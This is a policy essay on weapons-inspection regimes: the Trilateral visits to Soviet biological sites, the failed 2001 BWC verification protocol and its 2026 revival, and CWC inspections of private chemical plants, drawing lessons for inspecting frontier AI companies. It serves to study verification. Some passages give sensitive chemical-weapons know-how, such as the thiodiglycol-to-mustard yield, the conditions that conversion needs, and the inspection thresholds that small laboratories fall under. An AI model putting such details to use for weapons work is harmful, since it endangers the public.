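President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had violated the treaty. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States reached the Trilateral Agreement. Russia promised access to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as commercial secrets were protected. In principle, visitors would give 24 hours' notice.

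Four more visits to Russian sites followed in 1993 and 1994. Each side could visit only four sites in a round, so the definition of a site mattered a great deal. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations. The Russians insisted on defining each site by its legal boundaries, and would open a neighbouring building only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. The visitors still found large production lines in buildings hardened against attack, chambers for testing aerosols, and space for weapons-filling lines.

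This is the most encouraging part of the history for anyone who wants to inspect dual-use work. Tucker is right that a modern plant can wash away all trace of a pathogen within hours, but a blast-proof building remains. The visitors could compare a plant's stated purpose with its design and ask why a civilian factory needed so much protection. But Pasechnik had told Western governments where to start looking, and the design of the buildings was better evidence of past work than of what was happening in 1994.

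The agreement was reciprocal, so Russian inspectors visited private companies in the West. In February 1994 they went to two Pfizer sites in the United States. One, at Vigo in Indiana, was a government weapons plant from the Second World War, and Kelly writes that its equipment clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was worried about trade secrets and admitted the inspectors only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm Pfizer's business, but says they sent "shock waves" through the American drug industry.

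Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool, had a much easier time. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the 1991 Gulf War. Government advisers helped the company handle requests for access, and it satisfied Kelly, at least, that it had never done forbidden work. The difference suggests that preparation matters a lot, so a government that wants companies to accept inspectors should probably send its own experts to help them first.

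The arrangement broke down over Russia's military laboratories, which the agreement's promise of access did not cover. Russia refused to open them, the visits lapsed after 1994, and officials under Vladimir Putin later denied that the Soviet programme had been offensive. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* says considerable uncertainty remains about whether Russia dismantled the programme it inherited. Private companies on the other side had meanwhile allowed visits under an agreement that never provided access to the most suspicious sites.

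### How good an example is it?

Joy was right that the United States acted without preconditions and judged itself safer for doing so. The best evidence is that when it learned the Soviet Union had cheated, it asked for inspections and didn't rebuild its own arsenal. New stocks would have added little protection and created more opportunities for accident and theft.

The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 support Joy's worry that a country's own research can arm its attackers. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that a scientist at Fort Detrick's defensive laboratory had sent them. The letters also show that relinquishment was incomplete, because the danger came from work that Nixon had allowed to continue.

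The effect on other countries is harder to judge. By the early 2000s, 144 states had joined the BWC, and governments that wanted biological weapons had to hide them. But Tucker estimated that since the treaty took effect, the number of countries that had such weapons or were actively pursuing them had risen from five to about a dozen. Some of these countries had joined the treaty. The norm made biological weapons disreputable, which may have kept other countries from pursuing them, but it didn't stop determined governments.

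The United States also sacrificed unusually little. It already had nuclear weapons that could destroy any enemy, and biological weapons would have been more useful to poorer rivals. Nixon assured the public that an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints" could not surprise the country, because the intelligence agencies would keep watch. But the agencies did not grasp the scale of the Soviet programme for nearly two decades. The United States could withstand this mistake because its safety didn't depend mainly on Soviet compliance, whereas with an existential risk it would.

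### Would a company be in the same position?

A company could sometimes match these conditions. Suppose a large vaccine maker has a small project to make a virus more transmissible. The project earns nothing, and a leak could ruin the company. Closing it would be in the company's interest even if every competitor carried on, much as closing the anthrax programme was in America's interest. A dominant company might also give up a cheap technology that would mostly help its smaller rivals, especially if it expected a law to make them give it up later.

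As Joy recognised, the comparison fails when the dangerous work is the product. The health department could take over the Army's laboratories, but a company's researchers may take their knowledge to a competitor. The dangerous work is the product at most frontier AI companies, because the general abilities that make their models dangerous are largely the ones customers pay for. These companies also have no equivalent of a nuclear arsenal to rely on instead.

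Companies also have fewer ways to watch each other. Nixon ordered the CIA to keep monitoring foreign programmes, but a company can't lawfully spy on a rival's laboratory and would have to rely on rumours, published research and departing employees. Governments with satellites and spies missed most of Biopreparat, so companies have little reason to trust each other's announcements that they have stopped.

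## Why does the biological weapons treaty have no inspectors?

The governments that wrote the BWC left inspectors out in 1972, when many of them thought biological weapons had little military use. They later spent ten years trying to add some. By 2001 they had a detailed draft, the BWC protocol, which would have sent small international teams into defence laboratories, vaccine plants and private drug factories. It came closest to the regime Joy had asked for. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

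### Ten years of negotiation

As the cold war wound down and suspicions grew that a few members were cheating, governments agreed to exchange information. From 1987 each was supposed to report every year on its relevant laboratories, but had no legal duty to do so, and many reports were incomplete or never arrived. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, says that governments turned towards a legally binding regime when this exchange seemed inadequate. In 1991 they commissioned a two-year expert study, VEREX, on whether compliance could be verified. A special conference received the report in September 1994 and set up an Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating in 1995.

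At that conference the United States asked for a strict regime, with mandatory, legally binding rules, short-notice visits, and commercial sites as open to investigation as government ones. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) quotes these proposals at length. Pearson, Dando and Sims are British academics who wrote for a University of Bradford project that had championed the protocol for years, so they are partisan, but they document their case well.

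About 55 countries took part in the talks and submitted more than 450 working papers. The United States contributed 16, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. In 1998 the United States joined 28 other countries in endorsing the main elements of the draft, which were declarations, visits, investigations and a small permanent organisation. In spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced the passages still in dispute with his own compromises. Negotiators called the result the composite text and hoped to finish it before a conference of the treaty's members that November.

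### How the draft would have worked

Each government would have declared its most relevant sites. Several activities triggered a declaration:

- a biological defence programme
- high or maximum containment laboratories, which have special barriers to keep dangerous pathogens in
- contained work on plant diseases
- work with pathogens or toxins on an agreed list
- certain kinds of production, such as vaccine making

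Canada expected to declare only 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 in total. The forms did not require trade secrets.

The new organisation would have analysed the declarations and picked sites at random for "transparency visits" to check that the declarations were accurate. A visit carried no accusation. Teams of up to four people could stay for two days, and no country would receive more than seven such visits a year. Pearson and colleagues assume that 3.6% of 2,500 declared sites worldwide would be visited each year, for a total of 90 visits. If every site were equally likely to be chosen, a given site would have about a 31% chance of at least one visit in ten years.

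If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, questions would be raised first in writing and then at a meeting. A team would make a "clarification visit" only if neither step settled the matter. Governments could also invite a team to give technical advice, which appealed to poorer countries that wanted help with disease control.

A suspected violation would have led to an investigation, the protocol's version of a challenge inspection. In a field investigation, investigators would have gone to the area of an alleged attack or suspicious outbreak. In a facility investigation, they would have entered a particular site, whether or not the government had declared it.

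A council of member states would vote on whether to investigate, but negotiators disagreed about the voting rule. Some wanted a red-light rule, which required a three-quarters vote to stop an investigation, and others wanted a green-light rule, which required a three-quarters vote to start one. If 40 council members all voted, 11 supporters could ensure that an investigation went ahead under the red-light rule, while 11 opponents could block it under the green-light rule.

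Company secrets had several protections. Visitors would negotiate with the host government over what they could see, under managed access rules nearly identical to those for chemical plants. The host could withhold whatever it thought necessary, but had to make every reasonable effort to answer the visitors' questions in another way. For instance, a vaccine maker might forbid photographs of its production line but show records of what it had grown there.

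This modest scheme would have added very little to the drug industry's workload, since it meant only a few more visitors and the US Food and Drug Administration already made some 22,000 inspections a year. The industry was more worried about what the visitors might take away or say afterwards.

### What drug companies wanted

The State Department coordinated the Russian visit to Pfizer in February 1994, under the separate Trilateral Agreement, and handled it poorly. The visit made American drug companies much warier of international inspections in general, seven months before governments agreed to negotiate a protocol.

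The companies also had a reason for caution that chemical firms mostly lacked. Many of them make their products with living cells, which can multiply, so an inspector who took a few bacteria from a production tank might leave with what was needed to make the product. According to American legislation of 1999, a single strain could represent a large proportion of a company's investment, and losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

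The industry's trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), accepted some forms of inspection. The August 2000 paper by Klotz and colleagues was a joint work by some PhRMA members and arms control specialists from the Federation of American Scientists. Its industry authors included managers from Merck and Glaxo Wellcome. Both groups supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but they disagreed about visits made without an accusation. The Federation thought these visits were essential, while PhRMA thought they put trade secrets and reputations at too much risk for what they would achieve.

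PhRMA's position makes sense because a company that accepted only investigations could reasonably expect never to be inspected. An investigation on suspicion of making weapons would hurt a company's reputation far more than a random visit, but investigations would hardly ever happen. Pearson and colleagues, who wanted them, expected them to be "extremely rare events" because they were so political.

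The two groups did agree on how American law should put the protocol into effect. A site's managers, rather than government officials, would decide what visitors could see. Companies would help prepare declarations about their sites and approve them before the government submitted them. They could comment on proposed inspectors, and everyone on a visit would be bound by a confidentiality agreement. These protections are sensible for an honest firm, but they would also let a dishonest manager choose what to show, although a manager who kept refusing access without offering an alternative would look suspicious.

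The agreement shows that companies were willing to bargain over the terms of access. Some industry experts remained interested after the protocol failed. In 2004 a group convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, proposed its own ways of monitoring the treaty.

### The American rejection

On 19 July 2001 the foreign ministers of the G8 countries, including the United States, welcomed efforts to agree on compliance measures for the BWC. The Ad Hoc Group met the following week, and more than 50 countries spoke in favour of working from the composite text. On 25 July the American negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley, announced that his government would not support the text "even with changes".

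*BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, reports Mahley's reasons. He said the protocol would do little to deter countries from seeking biological weapons and would not help the United States verify whether others were complying. But he said it would endanger the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. He also objected that some countries were using the talks to attack export controls on dual-use equipment. A State Department official said a review had found 37 problems with the draft.

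Reporters asked Mahley the same day whether the drug industry was behind the decision. He called this "incorrect" and said that all the relevant agencies had judged whether the protocol would meet American security objectives at an acceptable cost (*Transcript: Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

Mahley had an obvious interest in denying that lobbying decided the matter, but he was probably right. Several parts of the government had their own objections. The State Department doubted that the protocol would catch violators, and the Commerce Department worried about business. The Defense Department and the CIA had secret biodefence research that inspections might expose. The New York Times revealed some of that research in September, which made their nervousness easier to understand.

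The industry's influence was less direct. Its demands helped weaken the visits during the negotiations, which gave American officials more reason to doubt that the visits would achieve anything. This is a serious problem for anyone designing inspections of companies, because each concession may be reasonable when a company asks for it, but together they can leave a regime that neither side thinks is worth the trouble.

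Most of the responsibility still belongs to the government. Any industry can be expected to resist new regulation, and officials have to decide whether its objections outweigh the public interest. Officials had also mishandled the Pfizer visit that made the companies wary.

A different administration might have accepted the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that President Clinton's team would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy for Clinton's National Security Council, replied that the team would have "embraced" it. Neither claim can be proved, but Harris knew the Clinton policy first-hand.

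The rejection stopped the talks, because the group worked by consensus and most countries saw no point in continuing without the United States. Delegates could not agree on a report of their work because they disagreed about whether it should blame the Americans. Mahley suggested alternatives, including stronger export controls, better resistance to disease and codes of ethics to remind people not to make biological weapons. The United States was now offering something like the oath Joy had wanted scientists to take, but without the inspections Joy had also wanted.

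### Would inspectors have exposed secrets?

Mahley argued that inspections would expose the secrets of honest companies and laboratories and would fail to find dishonest ones. These two objections need different evidence.

Governments had held practice visits to test whether inspections would put secrets at risk. Pearson and colleagues list 11 papers on these visits that governments submitted between 1996 and 2000. The sites included vaccine plants, visited in Iran and in a joint British and Brazilian trial; drug facilities in Britain and Austria; industrial plants in Switzerland and Germany; and biodefence laboratories in Spain and Australia. Observers from other countries attended several of the visits. Pearson and colleagues report that the kind of visits described in the composite text posed minimal risk to commercial or national security information.

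The hosts had volunteered, and many of their governments wanted the protocol to succeed, so they may have been inclined to report good results. The visitors also lacked a spy's motive to steal anything. Still, the trials covered many kinds of site in countries with different interests, and are better evidence than either side's predictions. None of the 11 trials took place in the United States, even though the 1999 legislation had proposed a series of them with American industry.

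Mahley had been more optimistic in September 2000, when he told a congressional subcommittee that inspections of American chemical firms and military sites had not compromised sensitive information. He was "confident" that the government could protect biological sites equally well by the time a protocol took effect. In July 2001 he said that the draft protocol's safeguards were not enough to eliminate unacceptable risks. Pearson and colleagues argue that the draft already had more safeguards than the chemical weapons treaty did when its negotiators finished it.

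The critics of the rejection have the stronger argument about commercial secrets. A living strain is easier to steal than a chemical recipe, but managers could refuse to let visitors take samples on a random visit and satisfy them with documents instead. Claims about military secrets are harder for outsiders to judge, because a government can't easily explain which secret a visit would have revealed without revealing it.

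### Would inspectors have missed violators?

The other objection, that there are too many sites to inspect, is much stronger. A biological weapons plant needs little that a vaccine plant doesn't already have, whereas a chemical weapons plant needs special equipment for toxic and corrosive ingredients. The United States estimated in its statement that the relevant sites on its territory alone numbered "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands". At seven visits a year, inspectors would need more than 1,400 years to visit 10,000 sites.

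The drafters dealt with this by concentrating on the few dozen most relevant sites in each country. That made the scheme affordable, but a violator would know which sites to avoid. In its statement, the United States complained that a government could hide a significant programme in sites it had no duty to declare. Pearson and colleagues fairly point out that the United States had itself argued for leaving out more biodefence and production sites. Its complaint was therefore hypocritical, though it may still have been correct.

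They also reply that the chemical treaty has similar gaps, since a country can wait until it needs a weapon to mix one from less toxic ingredients, and no treaty requires countries to declare every chemical plant capable of making weapons. This shows that chemical inspections are less reliable than the American statement implied, but not that biological inspections would work.

Pearson and colleagues make their better argument when they compare the protocol with the treaty as it stood, under which governments relied on patchy voluntary reports, press stories and spies. By that standard, even a few dozen declarations and a right to ask questions would be a gain. Mahley found the protocol useless because he compared it with a system that would catch determined violators. But under the protocol, a violator would risk visitors noticing something odd at a declared site, or a defector or intelligence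 agency leading investigators to an undeclared one.

If the protocol had been in force in the 1980s and Moscow had joined it, it would probably have aroused suspicion about the Soviet programme earlier without proving anything. The government would have had to declare the Biopreparat institutes that worked on plague and smallpox, or lie about them. If it had declared all of the 50 or so sites in the programme, covering them at seven visits a year would have taken about seven years. Each visit would have involved four people and lasted two days. They might have noticed the same suspicious buildings as the Trilateral visitors did, but those visitors had a defector's information and still met evasions and locked doors.

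Pearson and colleagues concede that a country contemplating biological weapons would be unlikely to join the protocol, because it couldn't be certain of hiding its activities. Other governments would at least learn something from its refusal to join. But the inspectors would then spend most of their time inspecting the innocent, which was one of Mahley's complaints.

Mahley thought that investigations of a particular suspicion "could have some effect", though not under the procedures in this draft. PhRMA and the Federation also supported such investigations. All sides therefore saw some value in inspecting a suspect, and routine visits were harder to agree on. But routine visits also help investigations, because they give inspectors practice and show them what normal work looks like. They also let companies learn that a visit need not ruin them.

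Fixing either objection tends to worsen the other, because more intrusive visits would catch more violators but expose more secrets, and protecting those secrets would give violators more places to hide things. The United States concluded in its statement that no acceptable balance existed. That was too pessimistic for a treaty meant to build confidence between governments, since random visits can do some good without catching everyone. The conclusion would be fairer for an existential risk, unless the dangerous work required something harder to hide than a fermenter.

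### The talks in 2026

Governments returned to verification in 2022, when a conference of the treaty's members created a working group on strengthening the treaty. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block its report.

The treaty's working group has not been designing an inspectorate. In February 2026 delegates agreed that the next conference, in 2027, should set up another open-ended group to discuss compliance and verification. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), they still disagreed about what the new group should consider. The chairman's draft mentioned "possible legally-binding measures", and some delegates objected to the word "possible" because they thought voluntary verification could never be effective. The United States wanted to focus on the treaty's first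 two articles, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy them. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some also wanted to verify the promise to cooperate on peaceful biology.

Richer countries have long seen verification mostly as a way to catch cheats, while many poorer ones also want access to technology in return for accepting it. This disagreement also made the protocol harder to negotiate, and companies have a stake in it because they own much of the technology.

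The August session went slowly. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes delegates who refused to publicly confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. The chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, adjourned early on the first day and told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. By the next morning they had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of the text, but the rest included some of the hardest issues. The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding", while Iran and Russia had objected to the draft in recent sessions. The session ended on 21 August with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

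NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted that five days of negotiation remained. The most contested issue was whether exporting countries could remain free to refuse to sell sensitive biological materials and technology. The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on their report that week. A path towards stronger verification was still under discussion.

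President Trump seemed to offer a faster route. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The speech raised hopes because an American government had ended the protocol talks. More than a year later, the treaty still has no such system in operation. On 7 December, Guterres reminded delegates that the BWC provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). In September 2026, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership vacuum" on advances in AI, especially those that bear on biological weapons.

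AI could help check compliance by comparing a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flagging sites that don't fit. But governments would still have to agree to make declarations and to allow visits to suspicious buildings, the two questions on which the protocol failed.

Some observers doubt that governments can agree on this subject. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI in making such weapons as "disconnected from reality". The BWC's history partly supports this view. Even if the working group succeeds in December and the 2027 conference accepts its report, governments will have agreed only to begin another discussion of verification. These conferences normally meet every five years, so the following one is due in 2032.

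## How do chemical weapons inspections work in private plants?

Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has inspectors. It took effect in 1997, and by August 2025 teams from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had made 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Most of these inspections were at ordinary commercial plants that nobody suspected of wrongdoing. They are a good way to check that companies handling large amounts of worrying chemicals are using them as declared, but they are much less effective for dealing with small laboratories, hidden sites and governments willing to lie.

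### Which plants have to let inspectors in

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and other toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals can be used to make weapons but also have some legitimate uses. Schedule 3 chemicals have large commercial markets. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

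The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because a pesticide factory might be able to switch to nerve agents. The rules are stricter for products containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common ingredients of chemical weapons.

| Type of chemical | Government declares a plant above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) | Notice | Longest visit |
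|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams, for medical, drug or other research | 100 grams | 24 hours | Set for each site |
| Schedule 2 | 1 tonne for most; 1 kg or 100 kg for the three most toxic | 10 tonnes for most; 10 kg or 1 tonne for the three most toxic | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic | 200 tonnes; 30 tonnes if it contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

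The notice periods and time limits come from the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections*. A first visit to a Schedule 1 site requires 72 hours' notice.

Governments must send in declarations every year, as OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reminds them. The inspection rules are in an annex, but the annexes bind members as fully as the main text does, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

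In Britain, officials collect information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025 only 76 of the entries were detailed declarations about particular sites, and 66 of those concerned unlisted organic chemicals. Most of the other organisations handled amounts below the thresholds, and the government adds these amounts up and reports them as national totals.

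The OPCW chooses which Schedule 2 plants to inspect largely by the risk they pose. It picks the other commercial plants partly at random, giving some weight to geography and to what it knows about each site. The treaty also caps how many of these less sensitive plants inspectors can visit in one country each year, at three plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 66 sites can receive six visits, while one with 1,000 can receive only 20. The cap limits the burden on countries with large chemical industries, but inspectors see a much smaller share of their plants as a result.

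From 2016 to 2025, inspectors made 40 visits to British producers of unlisted organic chemicals and 11 to Schedule 2 sites. At that rate, a typical producer of unlisted chemicals would be inspected about once every 19 years, and a Schedule 2 site about once every ten. The pandemic reduced the number of visits to both, but even in a normal year inspectors don't visit most plants.

### From the notice to the final report

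Suppose Alder Laboratories, the invented firm that processes thiodiglycol for inks, buys 40 tonnes of it a year. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, and Alder is well over the 10-tonne threshold for inspection. The OPCW must notify Alder's government at least 48 hours before inspectors reach the plant, according to the treaty text in Acts Online's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals*.

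The team is usually a few people, mostly chemists and chemical engineers. National officials go with them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security leads and escorts the visits, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. If an American company refuses entry, the government needs a warrant. The inspectors have diplomatic immunity, so Alder couldn't easily sue one who leaked its secrets.

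Alder's managers begin with a briefing of up to three hours on the site, its safety rules and any areas they want to restrict. They and the inspectors then agree on a plan. Schedule 2 plants normally have a standing agreement on access, so the two sides don't have to renegotiate it at every visit. The inspectors can stay for up to 96 hours, or longer if both sides agree.

Much of the work is accounting. The inspectors compare Alder's declaration with its delivery notes, stock records and production logs. If Alder started the year with 3 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 40 and ended with 5, then 38 tonnes should have gone into ink. If the production logs account for only 36, Alder has to explain what happened to the other 2 tonnes. The cause might be a faulty scale, but inspectors can't assume that, because 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol could in theory make about 2.6 tonnes of mustard gas.

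Inspectors also walk through the plant. Turning thiodiglycol into mustard gas requires a source of chlorine, equipment that resists corrosion and good protection for the workers. Mixing it into ink requires none of these, so inspectors would ask about corrosion-resistant pipes or an unusually powerful ventilation system.

The inspectors may ask for samples. Alder's staff usually take them while the inspectors watch, and can keep duplicates. The team tests the samples on site if possible, with an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its parts by their mass. Mustard gas breaks down in water into thiodiglycol, the chemical Alder is supposed to have, so a trace of thiodiglycol in the drains doesn't show whether the plant has made mustard gas. The inspectors also need the stock records and the tour.

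Inspectors do not take samples on every visit. Britain received five routine inspections in 2025, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero mentions sampling at only one of the three industrial sites inspected. American law forbids sending samples abroad for analysis, which makes it harder to settle a disputed result at an American plant.

Within 24 hours of finishing, the team goes over its preliminary findings with the hosts. It has ten days to write a confidential final report. Alder's government can add comments, and the report must reach the head of the OPCW within 30 days of the inspection. For an honest firm, the worst outcome is usually that its government has to correct a declaration.

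### How a company keeps its secrets

The government holds the right to restrict what inspectors see, so a company depends on the official escorts to argue on its behalf. Acts Online's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, the treaty text for plants that make unlisted chemicals, lets the government use the managed access rules written for challenge inspections.

Those rules let a host's staff put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. Staff can also limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. If a site has many buildings, the host can ask inspectors to choose a certain number at random to inspect, and in exceptional cases it can admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with weapons.

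Birch Chemicals, another invented firm, makes an insecticide that contains phosphorus. Its competitors would like to know which catalyst it uses and at what temperature. When inspectors arrive, Birch's managers tell them the catalyst room is off limits. The inspectors object that the room is large enough to contain a second production line.

After some negotiation, Birch covers the catalyst vessel and the temperature displays. One inspector walks through the room and confirms that it contains no other reactor, while the others trace the pipes going in and out. The team then chooses to sample the reactor's outlet and a waste drum. The team's instrument runs in a restricted mode, where software compares the results with a library of listed chemicals and their breakdown products and displays only the matches.

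This can work because nerve agents differ chemically from most insecticides. Sarin and VX have a carbon atom attached directly to the phosphorus, whereas Birch's product has oxygen and sulphur there. If Birch had been making sarin in that equipment, the samples would probably contain sarin, one of its ingredients or something it breaks down into. The inspectors can therefore get good evidence that Birch isn't making nerve agents without learning how it makes its insecticide.

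The evidence isn't conclusive, because two clean samples don't show what Birch made last year and a careful cheat could have replaced the pipes. But Birch can show inspectors what its reactor produces, which is what they want to know, without revealing the production method its competitors want to learn.

### What the inspectors do in a year

In 2025 the OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were plants making unlisted chemicals, 49 were Schedule 2 sites, 11 were Schedule 1 sites and 10 were Schedule 3 sites. Several thousand plants worldwide are open to inspection, so a year's visits cover only a small fraction of them.

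The plan was for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The normal number before the pandemic was 241, according to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). The UK government also wants to restore that number, according to its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

The OPCW employs roughly 500 people. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). That is cheap for a worldwide inspectorate, but governments don't always pay their share. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that a quarter of the annual budget was missing in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. Kommersant's *Глава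 ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reports her warning that operations might stop from 1 January. A large member can therefore disrupt inspections everywhere by not paying, even if it stays in the treaty and accepts every inspection.

The inspections have found very little wrong in private industry. All the British visits in 2025 ended without unresolved issues. The problems inspectors do find are generally mistakes in declarations, and there is no public case of a routine visit catching a company making chemical weapons. Perhaps the risk of a visit deters companies, or perhaps hardly any wanted to make weapons. The record doesn't show which, but it does show that inspectors can visit thousands of commercial plants without obvious harm to the industry.

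The OPCW's clearest achievement is the destruction of the chemical weapons that its members declared. By 2023, they had destroyed all 72,304 tons.

### Why the chemical industry helped

Chemical trade associations in the United States, Europe and elsewhere advised the negotiators for years, and companies volunteered their plants for trial inspections. They wanted to protect the industry's reputation, because Western firms had sold Iraq ingredients for the gas it used in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish population.

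Companies also expected some kind of treaty, and by taking part they could get rules acceptable to them. The thresholds are set in tonnes, which exempts most small firms, and the confidentiality rules reflect what plant managers said they needed. Drug makers had less to gain from a similar bargain because an inspector might take away a living strain.

The ban also threatened very few products. Chemical warfare agents have little if any civilian use (Paris 2002, *The Expansion of the Biological Weapons Convention*), so a chemical company could support a ban on sarin without giving up anything it sold.

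Trade gave companies a further reason to support the treaty once it existed. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, American manufacturers lobbied for it, warning that staying out could cost them as much as $600 million a year in sales. The most useful lesson for other industries is probably that companies will accept inspections much more readily if refusing them means losing customers.

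### The inspection that nobody requests

Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including an undeclared private plant. Under the treaty's red-light rule, 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council must vote against the inspection to stop it. On paper, this power is much stronger than the routine visits in the failed biological protocol, but no government had used it as of late 2025.

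Under the annex published by the U.S. Department of State, inspectors secure the site and monitor its exits before they go in. The host government can take up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them past the perimeter. It could hide papers and move small items in that time, but it would struggle to remove a production line under observation. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

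Governments probably avoid challenge inspections mostly for political reasons. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or dishonest and the suspect looks innocent. The accused country might also demand an inspection in return. It is easier for governments to ask for an explanation, or to invite OPCW experts to their own territory to analyse samples. Ukraine has invited them three times, and the experts confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a riot-control gas that the treaty bans as a method of warfare.

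The OPCW depends on governments to make accusations. Its head told the Executive Council in March 2026 that it had "no authority to act on its own initiative" over allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan. An inspectorate with this limit may never get to use its powers, even if they are excellent.

### What happens below the thresholds and outside the declarations

A research laboratory can make up to 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year without appearing in any declaration to the OPCW, whose inspectors don't check most work on this scale. The allowance is sensible for medical research, but 100 grams of a nerve agent contains many lethal doses. Governments can fill part of the gap with national licences. In 2025 Britain licensed 11 organisations to work with Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes, and allowed two of them to produce the chemicals.

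Poisons that the treaty doesn't list are even harder to police through inspections. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog. Chemists learned to make it in the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. The OPCW's head said that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon under the treaty when someone uses it to kill or harm. The ban therefore covers epibatidine, but a laboratory making a few grams of it would be far below the 200-tonne threshold for inspecting a plant.

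Someone who intends to break the law can also choose not to declare a site. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, made the nerve agent in its own building. The treaty was not yet in force, but the sect would almost certainly not have declared the building. Police and neighbours would have had a better chance than the OPCW of noticing that something was wrong.

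Syria shows that a government can hide chemical weapons from inspectors. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified that all of it had been destroyed. But the inspectors could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and they documented numerous later chemical attacks, some of which they attributed to the Syrian armed forces. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) describes these attacks as part of President Bashar al-Assad's attempt to stay in power.

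Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors back in. The inspectors now think that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the old programme. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW has confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

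Even a cooperative host can fail to preserve evidence. Former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the inspectors asked the authorities to leave them in place. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and officials said someone had taken them to a scrapyard the month before.

Industry inspections still make it harder for a government to run a weapons programme inside its large commercial plants, so it has to build a secret supply chain that spies and defectors may discover.

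### What can inspectors check without a substance to measure?

Much of the system depends on chemicals being physical. Inspectors can identify a molecule, check whether it is on a list, and measure its quantity in the same units in every country. They can also compare purchases with stocks and look for residues in pipes. Managed access depends on this too, because Birch can hide almost everything about its process and still let the team test what comes out.

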